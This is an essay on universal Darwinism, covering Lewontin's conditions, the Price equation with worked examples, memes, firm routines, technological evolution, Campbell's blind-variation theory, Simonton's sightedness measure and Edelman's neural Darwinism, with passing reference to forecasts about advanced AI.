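# Universal Darwinism, Intentional Design and the Future of Advanced AI

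## Natural selection stated without biology

Universal Darwinism, also called generalised Darwinism, is the view that variation, selection and inheritance explain adaptation wherever it occurs, including in languages, technologies and trains of thought. Charles Darwin's theory explains how organisms come to fit their surroundings without a designer: organisms differ, some differences help them leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents, so helpful traits accumulate over generations. Universal Darwinists hold that this explanation never depended on organisms. Their critics answer that human inventions, unlike mutations, are made with foresight. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge calculates a design instead of building bridges at random and keeping the ones that stand. For most of its history this was a dispute about culture and science, but it now also bears on forecasts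 of advanced AI. Some researchers expect competition among self-spreading AI systems to determine what AI becomes, while others compare AI to crops and livestock, whose breeders decide which plants and animals reproduce.

The idea is almost as old as *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper letter that treated machines as a new form of life, evolving with human help and likely to overtake humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* recounts that Darwin himself applied natural selection to words, and meant it literally. The same entry credits the philosopher William James, writing in 1880, with seeing that Darwin's scheme was distinctive because it separated the causes that produce a variation from the causes that preserve it. James thought a society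 explains whether a genius catches on, but not why the genius is born. The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the scheme to creative thought in 1960. The biologist Richard Dawkins supplied the name in a 1983 essay, "Universal Darwinism", but he used it to argue that life on any planet would owe its adaptations to natural selection, and the term came to be used more widely only later.

### Lewontin's conditions

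The usual starting point is geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. Lewontin later dropped the requirement that reproductive success itself be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explains why. Suppose tall people have more children than short people, and children inherit height. Average height rises in the next generation even if height has no effect on reproductive success from then on. So the conditions most people now use are that members of a population vary, that the variation affects how many offspring or copies they leave, and that the offspring inherit it.

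Songs can meet all three. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, imagines a population of singers, some of whose songs are more predictable than others because they repeat whole phrases and use few notes. If the singers of these simpler songs attract more learners, and learners end up singing roughly as their teachers did, songs will get simpler from one generation of singers to the next. The singers pass on a way of singing and don't need to have children, so a "generation" here is just a round of learning.

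Lewontin said explicitly that he had specified no mechanism of inheritance, and that culture would serve as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. He also described experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues that involved no living organisms. They mixed RNA, a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks of RNA in a test tube, and faster-copying mutants took over. When a chemical that hinders copying was present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

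Counting copies requires knowing what descends from what. A lineage is a chain of such descents, as when a pupil learns a song from a teacher, who learned it from an earlier singer. Nettle treats distinct individuals with one-way, countable links between ancestor and descendant as a prerequisite of any Darwinian account. Cultural cases without them are easy to find. When two theorists keep rewriting each other's drafts, neither draft is simply the parent of the other, and there is no good way to count the offspring of either.

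Another account of selection, from Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull, separates two roles. Dawkins calls anything that passes on its structure through copies a replicator. Genes are the standard case, and his "memes", units of culture that spread by imitation, are another. Hull's interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, is the thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. An organism is an interactor. In manufacturing, the blueprint would be the replicator and the product the interactor, since the factory reprints or discards the blueprint depending on whether customers buy the product. The distinction is useful, but Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not require replicators. Offspring need only resemble their own parents more than they resemble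 other members of the parents' generation, so the songs still qualify even if learners copy them imperfectly.

### Two places for purpose

Lewontin's conditions do not specify where the variation comes from. Variation is blind when new variants are no more likely to arise because they would be useful. For example, the usefulness of thick fur in a cold winter does not make a mutation for it more likely. Blind variants still have causes and need not be equally likely. Radiation causes mutations, and some mutations are much more common than others. Variation is directed when learning, reasoning or calculation biases it towards what would be useful, as with the engineer's bridge.

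A few statements of the theory require variation to be random. Godfrey-Smith omits this requirement and says that selection can also act on directed variation, although it may then explain less. Much of the dispute over universal Darwinism is about how much less selection explains when variation is directed.

Purpose can also guide the choice of what to copy. A pigeon breeder who lets only the birds with the best tails mate is practising artificial selection, but doesn't need to know how to make a better tail. The theory covers such cases. George Price wanted a definition of selection that would apply to chemistry, economics and language as well as genetics. In *The Nature of Selection*, a manuscript from about 1971 published two decades after his death, Price (1995) counts something as selection whether it is produced by a natural force or by an intelligent agent's preferences and calculations.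 Godfrey-Smith likewise denies that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has theoretical importance within biology, where much "natural" selection already depends on choice, as when peahens choose mates.

Universal Darwinism can therefore accommodate a breeder, who chooses which variants reproduce. Forecasters should still care whether there is a breeder, since breeders can change which traits they select for. An inventor, who designs new variants, is harder to accommodate, and it helps to account for the effects of breeders and inventors separately.

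### The Price equation

Price (1970) published one. For any trait that one can measure as a number,

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one parent, and z̄ is its average over all the parents. Δz̄ is the change in that average from the parents to their offspring, while Δz, without the bar, is the change in the trait from one parent to the average of its own offspring. The fitness w is the number of offspring or copies a parent leaves, and w̄ is its average over the parents. E is also an average over the parents. The covariance Cov(w,z) is the average of wz minus w̄z̄, and it is positive when parents with high z tend to leave more offspring.

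If each parent contributes w offspring with an average trait value of z + Δz, the offspring average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parental average, z̄, gives Price's equation for the change in the average trait, Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄, because E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ equals Cov(w,z)/w̄. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, takes the same steps with fitness measured relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out. He calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

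Take four designs for a device, with performance 1, 2, 3 and 4. Manufacturers ignore the first, copy the second and third once each, and copy the fourth twice.

| Design | Performance z | Copies w | w × z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The covariance is 3.25 − (1 × 2.5) = 0.75. If the copies are exact, Δz is zero throughout, so the covariance accounts for the whole change in average performance. The new generation has performances of 2, 3, 4 and 4, which raises the average from 2.5 to 3.25. The covariance also equals the variance of performance (1.25) multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating copies to performance (0.6). Gardner sees Darwin's basic argument in this product. Selection contributes nothing if performance doesn't vary, which makes the variance zero, or if performance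 has no link to copying, which makes the slope zero.

If designers improve each copy by 0.5 before it goes out, the transmission term is 0.5 and the average rises by 1.25, with selection accounting for 60% of the rise. If they improve each copy by 3 instead, the new generation has performances of 5, 6, 7 and 7, and the average rises by 3.75. Selection still contributes 0.75, but that is only a fifth of the rise. The worst new device beats the best old one, and even a copy of the rejected design A, improved by 3, would have equalled the original D.

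The split is this clear only because the designers improved everything equally. If they instead work on D alone and improve each of its copies by 1, the average again rises by 1.25, and the equation above again assigns 0.75 to selection and 0.5 to transmission. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers another version, in which transmission is the plain average of Δz over the parents, whether or not they leave copies. That version assigns 0.25 to transmission and 1.0 to selection. Godfrey-Smith finds neither version superior in principle, because the disputed 0.25 comes from fitness and improvement acting together. When designers put most effort into whatever is selling best, as one would expect, there may be no single right figure for selection's share.

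### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an identity, true because of how its terms are defined, so it would hold whatever happened to the four designs. Gardner reports a complaint by van Veelen and colleagues that this makes it as empty as a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that the equation is meant to define selection, not to predict anything, and that its definition is more general than any model with a mechanism could provide. That seems right, but because the equation applies to nearly everything, showing that it applies to culture or technology does little to establish universal Darwinism.

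Price himself applied his work to cases without biological reproduction. In 1970 he applied the equation to students taking a course. If the chance of passing depends on IQ, the covariance term gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who complete the course, and the other term accounts for any change in the students' IQs during the course. In the later manuscript he applied his general model of selection to Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, treating the paintings as the first population and the number of bars of music about each painting as its yield.

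*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) goes much further. It derives from the Price equation a form common to natural selection, Bayesian updating (the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence) and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by small steps in whichever direction most improves performance. It also covers Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. To get from a population to a single network, Frank shrinks the spread of trait values towards a point. In that limit, the slope relating fitness to the trait becomes an ordinary gradient, and a measure of curvature replaces the variance. Sharing this form does not make a process Darwinian, because the form also fits a lone network adjusting its weights, which has no rivals and leaves no copies. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an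 empirical hypothesis.

The equation leaves out causes. If the manufacturers had chosen by lot and D had come up twice by luck, the covariance would still be 0.75. A trait can also become more common because it occurs together with another trait that is being selected. Price mentions a prospector who picks out ore by its visible gold and so collects silver that he never noticed. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds the requirement that, for a trait to evolve by natural selection, differences in that trait must be part of the reason why some members out-reproduce others. Checking this requires looking at how the copying happened.

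In genetics, Nettle points out, the transmission term is usually close to zero because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are not biased towards usefulness, so a sustained trend towards better design is good evidence of selection. Human learners, however, forget parts of what they learn and tidy up or improve others. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five old ones. In one run, simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In a third, singers of complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, who failed to reproduce the hard parts. The graphs of average complexity show almost the same decline in all three runs, although selection caused it in the first, was absent from the second and favoured complexity in the third.

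Nettle would reserve "Darwinian" for cases with clear lineages in which selection does a prominent share of the designing. Godfrey-Smith's conditions admit more cases, and he later made being Darwinian a matter of degree. On either view, a record of steady improvement in songs or machines does not settle whether the change was Darwinian, since designers working on every copy could have produced the same record. This leaves open what selection explains when people make the variants on purpose.

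## The case that culture and technology evolve by natural selection

### Why selection and not luck

Dawkins's 1983 essay *Universal Darwinism* starts from what he calls adaptive complexity. An eye has many parts, and nearly every other arrangement of them would be useless for seeing, so an eye is very unlikely to arise by chance. Biologists had proposed alternatives to natural selection, including an inner drive towards perfection, sudden large mutations, and the inheritance of characteristics that parents acquire during their lives. Dawkins argued that these would fail to explain eyes even if they were real. Exercise makes muscles bigger, and perhaps parents could pass that on, but light passing through a lens doesn't make the lens any clearer. He concluded that only Darwinian selection is "in principle capable of doing the job" (quoted in the abstract of a lecture by the philosopher Tim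 Lewens, 2021).

Selection can work because it is cumulative, meaning each round of copying starts from the survivors of the previous round. Dawkins later illustrated this with a program that searched for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Someone typing letters and spaces at random has about one chance in 10^40 of producing the line on any one attempt. The program made many copies of a random string, with occasional errors, then kept the copy closest to the line and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the line in 43 generations on its first run. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one respect, because natural selection has no distant target.

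Sorting achieves much less without copying. In *Darwinism Extended*, Buskes (2013) illustrates this with Dawkins's example of the solar system. Objects whose speed did not suit their distance from the sun fell into it, hit something else or drifted off into space, leaving the fairly stable set of planets we see today. But planets don't have offspring, so there was no second round of sorting to build on the first.

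If cumulative selection produces adaptation, the material should not matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that reliably produces its result even though no step requires intelligence. Long division is an algorithm, and it works equally well in pencil or chalk. Dennett calls this independence from the material "substrate neutrality". He also gives the example of a knockout tournament. If 1,024 people pair off to toss coins and the losers drop out each round, after ten rounds someone is certain to have won ten tosses in a row. If they play tennis instead, the same procedure will probably find a good tennis player, even if the organiser knows nothing about tennis. Dennett thinks natural selection works in the same mindless way, so it should be able to produce adaptation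 in any medium that allows variation, copying and differences in success.

In *Without Miracles*, Cziko (1995) extends Dawkins's argument to other cases in which one thing fits another too well for luck to explain. I don't think the argument transfers so easily.

A telescope is also too well arranged to be the result of luck, but people design telescopes. Lewens argues that adaptation always requires some interplay of variation and selection somewhere in the adapted system's history. A telescope meets that requirement if its maker's brain evolved, so universal Darwinists need further evidence to show that telescopes themselves evolve by selection.

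Buskes argues that human culture accumulates, and that it now contains tools and practices no single person could have invented from scratch. Individual designers therefore can't be the whole explanation, and each generation must be building on what earlier ones kept. This is a good argument for cumulative change but a weaker one for selection, since designers who improve every copy could have the same effect.

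### Memes and the third replicator

The narrow version of universal Darwinism looks for cultural counterparts of genes. Dawkins proposed memes for this role in 1976, and *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (Brey, 2008) gives the idea of a handshake, the concept of heaven and the notion of a semicolon as examples. Calling an idea a meme adds the claim that it spreads if it gets people to repeat it, whether or not they benefit. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to copy it does its recipients no good, but they copy it anyway. Explanations of culture that consider only how a custom benefits its practitioners have trouble accounting for chain letters.

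The psychologist Susan Blackmore developed the theory in *The Meme Machine* (1999). Christian's *Universal Darwinism and Human History* quotes her version of Darwin's argument, which adds to Lewontin's conditions the requirement that not all creatures can survive. Blackmore holds that ideas compete in the same way, because people come across far more of them than they can remember or repeat.

Dawkins had also suggested that any new kind of replicator will tend to take over and start its own evolution. In talks and articles from 2008 onwards, Blackmore applied this to machines. Genes, the first replicator, produced brains that could imitate, which allowed memes, the second replicator, to spread. She argued that computers and phones were becoming copying machinery themselves. She counts digital information as a third replicator once machines copy, vary and select it without people, and called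 it "temes" (technological memes) and later "tremes". Selection would then favour whatever information gets machines to copy it, whether or not people want it.

Her claim depends on machines doing all three. They already copy files far more accurately than anyone copied a song. But a photograph that thousands of people forward is still an ordinary meme, because people choose what to forward. Computer viruses come closer. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, whose work Brey discusses, counts them as artefacts that are themselves replicators. Even so, a virus that only makes exact copies of itself doesn't evolve.

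### Firms and their routines

Christian thinks biology's success made the narrow version of Darwinism look like the only one. In the 1930s and 1940s biologists merged natural selection with genetics, which left the impression that any Darwinian process must have discrete replicators, separate bodies in which to test them, and random variation. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, who study how firms and institutions change, see the genetics as an addition to Darwin's theory, not part of its core. In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (2006), they say their argument doesn't depend on whether the things that replicate in society are called memes or something else.

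This broad version starts from populations whose members differ from one another, wear out or die, need locally scarce resources, and can keep solutions to their problems and pass them on. Animals and business firms both fit this description. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that to explain how such a population changes, we must explain where its variety comes from and what replenishes it (variation), how useful solutions persist (inheritance), and why some members last longer or attract more imitators than others (selection).

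In firms, the solutions that persist are mostly habits and routines. A routine is a regular way of doing something that staff have learned, such as how a shop decides when to reorder stock. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of industrial change around routines in 1982. Hodgson and Knudsen use Hull's terms and treat the routine as the replicator and the firm as the interactor. Suppose a restaurant chain has a way of training cooks that lets it open branches quickly. The method spreads with the branches, and further when rivals hire the chain's managers. Diners choose between restaurants without knowing how the cooks were trained, but their choices still determine which training methods become common.

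Hodgson and Knudsen's principle of inheritance is looser than Lewontin's, because it covers solutions that a firm keeps as well as those it passes on. A bank that has kept the same lending rules for a century satisfies the principle, although it has no offspring. This makes the theory easier to apply but can hide the difference between keeping a solution and passing it on. If competition bankrupts badly run banks and nobody copies the good ones, banking resembles Buskes's solar system, and the only changes that accumulate are those the surviving banks make themselves.

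Bernard Mandeville and Adam Smith explained in the eighteenth century how orderly institutions can arise without anyone planning them. According to Hodgson and Knudsen, Mandeville and Smith gave only limited insight into why some of these institutions survive while others disappear, which Darwinian selection explains. Hodgson and Knudsen expect selection to produce firms that are tolerably efficient in their surroundings, but see no reason to think that the results will be optimal or just.

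### Cotton gins and landing gear

Machines leave better records than songs or beliefs do, so it should be easier to check whether new ones descend from old ones. The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that they do, and that even famous inventions have close predecessors. Indian cotton workers had long used a device whose rollers pulled the fibre through and left the seeds behind, and Basalla treats Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 as its descendant. The inventors of barbed wire imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers were already planting.

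As Brey explains, Basalla compares a type of artefact to a species and each artefact to one of its members. There are many kinds of hammer, and economic, military, social and cultural pressures influence which kinds people keep making. But Basalla calls this a metaphor and says the process is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection, because people consciously make the variants and choose among them. He is right to be careful, since continuity between artefacts is evidence that later ones descend from earlier ones, but not that selection shaped them.

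Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, studied how aircraft designers chose between fixed and folding wheels. Fixed wheels hang below an aeroplane in flight and slow it down, and the designers of fast aircraft eventually settled on wheels that fold away. Vincenti's 1994 study shows that this solution was not obvious in the early 1930s, although it looks obvious in hindsight. Folding wheels needed a heavy and complicated mechanism, and designers could avoid much of the drag by putting fixed wheels inside streamlined casings. John Northrop, one of the most innovative American designers, stayed with fixed wheels for several years while others tried different ways of folding theirs. Vincenti thought Northrop's choice was reasonable at the speeds of the time. Drag increases roughly with the square of speed, while the mechanism weighs the same at any speed, so folding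 wheels gained the advantage as aircraft got faster.

Vincenti, following Campbell, called this process blind because the engineers could not know in advance which solution would win. Mutations are blind in a stronger sense, because they arise without regard to usefulness. Every serious landing gear design was an intelligent attempt to deal with drag, weight and reliability, so usefulness had already shaped the variants before any of them flew. Still, the engineers needed experience with actual aircraft to settle which design was best.

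Other theorists think that something besides artefacts evolves. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that techniques do, since a new technique, such as a new way of washing one's hands, may involve no new artefact. He compares techniques to organisms and the "useful knowledge" behind them to genes. For example, the old theory that disease came from an imbalance of bodily fluids gave rise to the technique of bleeding patients with fevers. Users judge a technique by its results and repeat it or drop it. Mokyr admits that the comparison with genes is loose, because a technique can outlive the knowledge behind it and can change that knowledge, as early steam engines influenced theoretical physics. Aunger thinks that memes and artefacts evolve together, each affecting the other, and that even a designer's new ideas come from blind variation and selection among memes.

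Brey judges these theories by six principles from biology. The three core principles are variation, heritability and differences in fitness. The other three are inheritance through genes, mutation and recombination, and blindness. Brey calls a theory strongly analogous to biological evolution if it has counterparts of all three core principles and at least one of the others.

| Theorist | What evolves | Counterpart of genes | Blind variation? | Brey's verdict |
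| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basalla | Artefacts | None | No | Weakly analogous |
| Mokyr | Techniques | Useful knowledge | No | Strongly analogous |
| Aunger | Memes and artefacts | Memes, in some cases | Yes | Strongly analogous |

These verdicts are based on counting similarities and do not measure how much selection explains. Brey rates Mokyr's theory as strongly analogous even though people do all the selecting in it, usually on purpose. Brey's more useful point is that designers can write manuals or train users, but have much less influence over what sells than over what goes on sale. The designer's wish for an easy grip is a good explanation of why a pan has a curved handle, but to explain why pans of that kind became common, you also need to know about shops, regulators, cooks and luck. I find this point the most convincing part of the case for technology, since it holds even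 if every new design is the product of careful thought.

### Units

Critics say that a theory of replicators should let us determine what counts as a single meme. Orchestras reproduce the whole of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, but many people can hum only the first four notes, so it is unclear whether the symphony is one meme or many. Blackmore replies that genes have the same problem. Dawkins counts as a gene any stretch of chromosome that lasts for enough generations to serve as a unit of selection, so genes have no fixed length. A meme could likewise be whatever people tend to copy as a unit.

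That reply is partly fair, since biologists studied heredity successfully for decades before they knew what genes were made of. But they could cross two strains of pea and count the offspring of each type, and memetics has no comparable method. Its supporters don't even agree on what to count. Brey reports that some regard a cake recipe as the meme and the cake as its expression, while Dawkins and Aunger reject any general division between memes and their expression.

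The broad version is easier to apply, since firms and cotton gins are easy to count, but their lineages are difficult to trace. Basalla points out that different types of artefact combine freely, whereas different species usually don't interbreed. A camera phone, for example, descends from both telephones and cameras, and it is hard to say how much of its success is due to each.

### Fidelity

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people usually reconstruct what they hear, using what they already know and find plausible, instead of copying it. If every retelling changes a story, improvements may disappear before selection can build on them.

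Suppose people pass on a new recipe *s* times as often as the usual one, and a fraction *q* of the copies preserve whatever makes it better. While the recipe is rare, it spreads if *s* × *q* is greater than 1. A recipe that people pass on twice as often can therefore spread even if they get nearly half the copies wrong, but one that they pass on only 5% more often needs more than 95% of its copies to be right. So inaccurate copying mainly threatens small improvements, which is awkward for universal Darwinists because cumulative selection is supposed to work by adding up small improvements.

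Dawkins replies, in his foreword to Blackmore's book, that some cultural copying corrects itself. He imagines a line of children in which each copies the previous child's drawing of a Chinese junk. By the twentieth child the boat will probably be unrecognisable. If each child instead teaches the next to fold a junk out of paper, one of them may forget a step and ruin it, but small inaccuracies don't build up. When a child folds the paper slightly off centre, the next child can see that the fold should go to the centre, and puts it there.

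This is a good answer to the worry about accumulating errors, but it also supports part of Sperber's argument, because the next child gets the fold right by working out what the last one was trying to do, which is a kind of reconstruction. Written instructions and engineering drawings further protect technology from copying errors, since people can check them against the original. Poor copying is therefore not a serious objection, at least for modern machines.

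### Emptiness

The broad version avoids many of these problems by claiming less, but its critics say it claims too little. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be "Generalized" and of what use would this be?*, point out that variation, selection and inheritance do not even distinguish Darwinism from its historical rivals in biology. Many supporters of the inheritance of acquired characteristics also accepted natural selection, as did some who believed that evolution proceeds by sudden jumps. These camps disagreed about how variation arises and how inheritance works, which the broad version leaves out.

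Levit, Hossfeld and Witt also ask what it has explained. Hodgson and Knudsen treat organisations and states as interactors, and routines and laws as their respective replicators. The critics find no detailed account of how selection and copying work in these cases, and no results beyond those Nelson and Winter had already obtained from a loose analogy with natural selection. They also worry that economists who look for variation, selection and inheritance will fit whatever they see into those categories and overlook the rest. Biologists, they say, worked from detailed findings to general principles instead.

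Hodgson and Knudsen accept part of this. The title of their paper ends "And Why Generalized Darwinism is Not Enough", and they say the three principles are always necessary but never sufficient. In their view, the principles show what an explanation has to include. For example, an economist who says firms adapt by learning still has to explain why some firms' lessons last and spread while others' don't.

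*Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory* (Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues, 2014) overstates the criticism when it calls the approach "both restrictive and empty". Its reason for "restrictive" is that the approach excludes mechanisms such as evolution by sudden jumps. But the three principles can't exclude very much if they are compatible with nearly every theory in the history of biology, as the 2011 paper argued.

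The charge of emptiness is more persuasive, at least for prediction. Knowing that banks' routines vary, persist and differ in success is not enough to predict which routine will spread. Reydon (2025) describes extensions of evolutionary theory beyond biology as a general style of thinking rather than straightforward applications of an accepted theory, which seems a fair description of the broad version. Memeticists made riskier claims by specifying what the replicators were and whose interests they served, but they have not found a reliable way to count them. With either version, anyone who wants to predict which routines or machines will become common has to find out who is choosing among them and what they are choosing for.

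## The case that design is trial and selection inside the mind

Universal Darwinists argue that design depends on trial and failure, even when an engineer seems to calculate a lighter bridge without either. On their account, some of the failures happened earlier, when past engineers learned which formulas to trust by relying on worse ones. Others happen in the engineer's mind, as she considers and rejects several designs before drawing one. If they are right, foresight is itself a product of variation and selection, and design only moves selection into the mind.

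### Campbell's substitutes for trial and error

Campbell put this reply in its standard form in 1960, in "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". Stein and Lipton (1989) describe the problem he wanted to solve as one of fit. Organisms fit their environments, what we see fits the world around us, and scientific theories fit the things they describe. Campbell thought all three kinds of fit arise because something produces variants, something selects among them by a consistent standard, and something preserves the ones selected.

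Campbell supported this mainly by quoting earlier philosophers. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's most active modern defender, criticizes him for offering neither data nor a formal proof (Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*). One of the philosophers Campbell quoted, Alexander Bain, had traced inventions to trial and error in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's advice but never read it, according to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*.

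Campbell argues that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. Looking where you already know the answer is teaches you nothing new, so learning something new requires guessing. He admits that animals and people often skip the guessing because they can see, remember or calculate, but he says these shortcuts rely on knowledge gained through earlier trials. He also claims that the shortcuts themselves work by trial and error, in a medium where errors do less harm. A ship in fog could find the channel by hitting rocks. With radar, it can instead send out pulses in every direction, regardless of where the rocks are, and the helmsman can steer by the echoes from the pulses that hit them.

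In a 1974 essay, "Evolutionary Epistemology", Campbell arranged such substitutes in a hierarchy of ten levels. The lowest level is illustrated by a single-celled animal that changes direction whenever something blocks it and remembers nothing. Higher levels include senses that work at a distance, habits, instincts, thinking, imitation, language and science. *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of Cziko's *Without Miracles*, calls thought in this scheme "substitute trial and error". The standards of selection are substitutes too. An animal that picks food by its sweetness uses a test its ancestors acquired because sweet things usually nourished them. The test fails with saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value.

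Campbell called trials "blind" if they met several conditions. They had to be independent of the conditions in which they occurred. A correct trial could be no more likely than an incorrect one, and no more likely at one point in a series than at another. Nor could a trial use the direction of the previous trial's error to correct it. Blind trials need not be random, since a radar beam that sweeps every direction in order is also blind. But Kronfeldner points out in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* (2009) that requiring correct and incorrect trials to be equally likely is stricter than what biologists require of mutations.

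Engineers do correct their errors. If a model bridge sags, they make the next one stiffer. Campbell answered that a search that seems to home in on its target must rely on a blind search at another level, where feedback picks out partial successes. That may often be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever a search doesn't look blind, Campbell can say the blind part is somewhere else.

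### Rats, Popperians and scissors

The psychologist B. F. Skinner came to a similar view from experiments on animals. A hungry rat presses a lever by accident, food arrives, and the rat then presses the lever more often. In "Selection by Consequences" (1981), Skinner grouped this kind of learning with natural selection and the evolution of cultures because in all three, past consequences explain what happens now. The rat presses the lever because pressing brought food before, so we don't have to assume it has a plan. Skinner hoped to explain human purposes in the same way. A farmer repeats a method that produced a good harvest, and Skinner thought such a method becomes part of a culture if it helps the group solve its problems.

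Simonton notes that Skinner largely overlooked the question of where new behaviour comes from and left it to a student, Robert Epstein. Skinner's rats also had to make their mistakes in the real world, whereas an engineer at a desk can try out some ideas mentally.

Dennett's tower of generate-and-test, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, fills this gap. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, inherit their behaviour and die if it is bad enough. Skinnerian creatures can try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, as long as the first mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions on a model of the world in their heads, so they can reject a bad idea without dying from it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that others have made. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors,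 which lets people cut cloth neatly without working out for themselves how to join two blades. Words and long division similarly help people think without having to invent these tools themselves.

Dennett argues that each floor needs only a modest addition to the one below. He calls a process that speeds up design a "crane" if simpler processes could have built it, and a "skyhook" if they could not have. He considers foresight a crane because a Popperian creature needs only an inner model, which ordinary evolution and learning can supply.

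This is a convincing account of how foresight could have arisen. It is less useful for predicting what designs will be like, because the mind sets the standard of selection as well as doing the selecting. If an engineer rejects a bridge for being ugly, traffic and weather never test it. The outside world can select only among the designs that their designers accept, and designers may reject many that would have done well.

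### How sighted an idea is

Campbell never defined blindness precisely enough to measure it. Simonton tries to, using three numbers for each idea that might occur to someone trying to solve a problem:

- *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start. The probabilities of all the ideas add up to at most 1.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be, from 0 to 1.
- *v* is how much the thinker knew about that usefulness beforehand, from 0 for complete ignorance to 1 for complete knowledge.

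All three are subjective, so they describe what the thinker expects and later concludes. The sightedness of a single idea is *p* × *u* × *v*. For a set of *k* ideas, Simonton's 2013 measure is the average,

S = (p₁u₁v₁ + p₂u₂v₂ + … + pₖuₖvₖ)/k

and the blindness of the set is 1 − S. He defines the creativity of an idea as (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), which makes an idea creative if it is original, useful and surprising.

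One of Simonton's examples is James Watson's search for how the four bases of DNA pair up. Watson had four possible arrangements and knew that one of them would work, so Simonton sets *v* at about a quarter for each. Suppose each arrangement was also equally likely to come to mind, which makes *p* a quarter. The three wrong arrangements have no usefulness, so they add nothing to the sum. Simonton says Watson didn't use Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases in DNA, and that they would have made the search far more sighted. For the sighted case, suppose the rules had given Watson the answer with certainty and he never considered another.

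| | Watson guessing | Watson certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas in the set, *k* | 4 | 1 |
| *p*, *u*, *v* of the right idea | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sightedness of the set | (0.25 × 1 × 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.016 | 1 |
| Blindness of the set | 0.984 | 0 |
| Creativity of the right idea | 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 | 0 |

The measure gives sensible scores at these extremes but odd ones in between. Because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the sightedness of a set of *k* ideas can't exceed 1/*k*. If Watson is certain of the answer but has a 1% chance of blurting out each of the three wrong ones first, the set's sightedness is 0.97/4, or about 0.24, although he knows everything he knew in the right-hand column. Simonton avoids this at the extreme by not counting ideas that have no chance of coming up, but the score then jumps from 0.24 to 1 when the three small probabilities fall to zero.

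In the 2022 paper he defines blindness by *v* alone, which is simpler and avoids the jump. But both versions have a deeper problem. A doctor's first guess at a diagnosis might nearly always be right even though she has no idea whether to trust it. Because *v* is zero, the guess counts as completely blind, and Simonton says explicitly that this would be so even if the probabilities of ideas matched their usefulness perfectly. Yet years of training have made the right diagnosis more likely to come to mind, which biologists would call directed variation. Simonton measures whether thinkers know that their ideas are good, whereas the dispute over design is mostly about whether good ideas are more likely to occur to them.

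With this measure, Simonton also concedes more to the critics than Campbell did. He says that someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula doesn't need trial and error, because the answer is sure to work. The same must be true of an engineer who works out the thickness of a beam from a table. So on Simonton's account, routine design isn't selection, even in the mind, and the Darwinian reply applies only to the parts of a design whose success is in doubt.

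### Selection in the brain

If thinking is literally a Darwinian process, something in the brain should vary and undergo selection. Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on antibodies, drew on immunology for his theory of what that something is. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling had proposed that an antibody gets its shape by folding around an invading molecule. According to the theory that replaced Pauling's over the following decades, the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies in advance, and the cells whose antibodies happen to fit the invader then multiply.

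Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* (1987) proposed that brains also produce variety and then select from it. As a brain grows, chance differences in how cells move, connect and die leave it with many groups of neurons, each wired a little differently. Experience then strengthens the connections of groups whose activity has good results and weakens those of the others. Signals running in both directions between brain regions, which Edelman called reentry, coordinate the selected groups.

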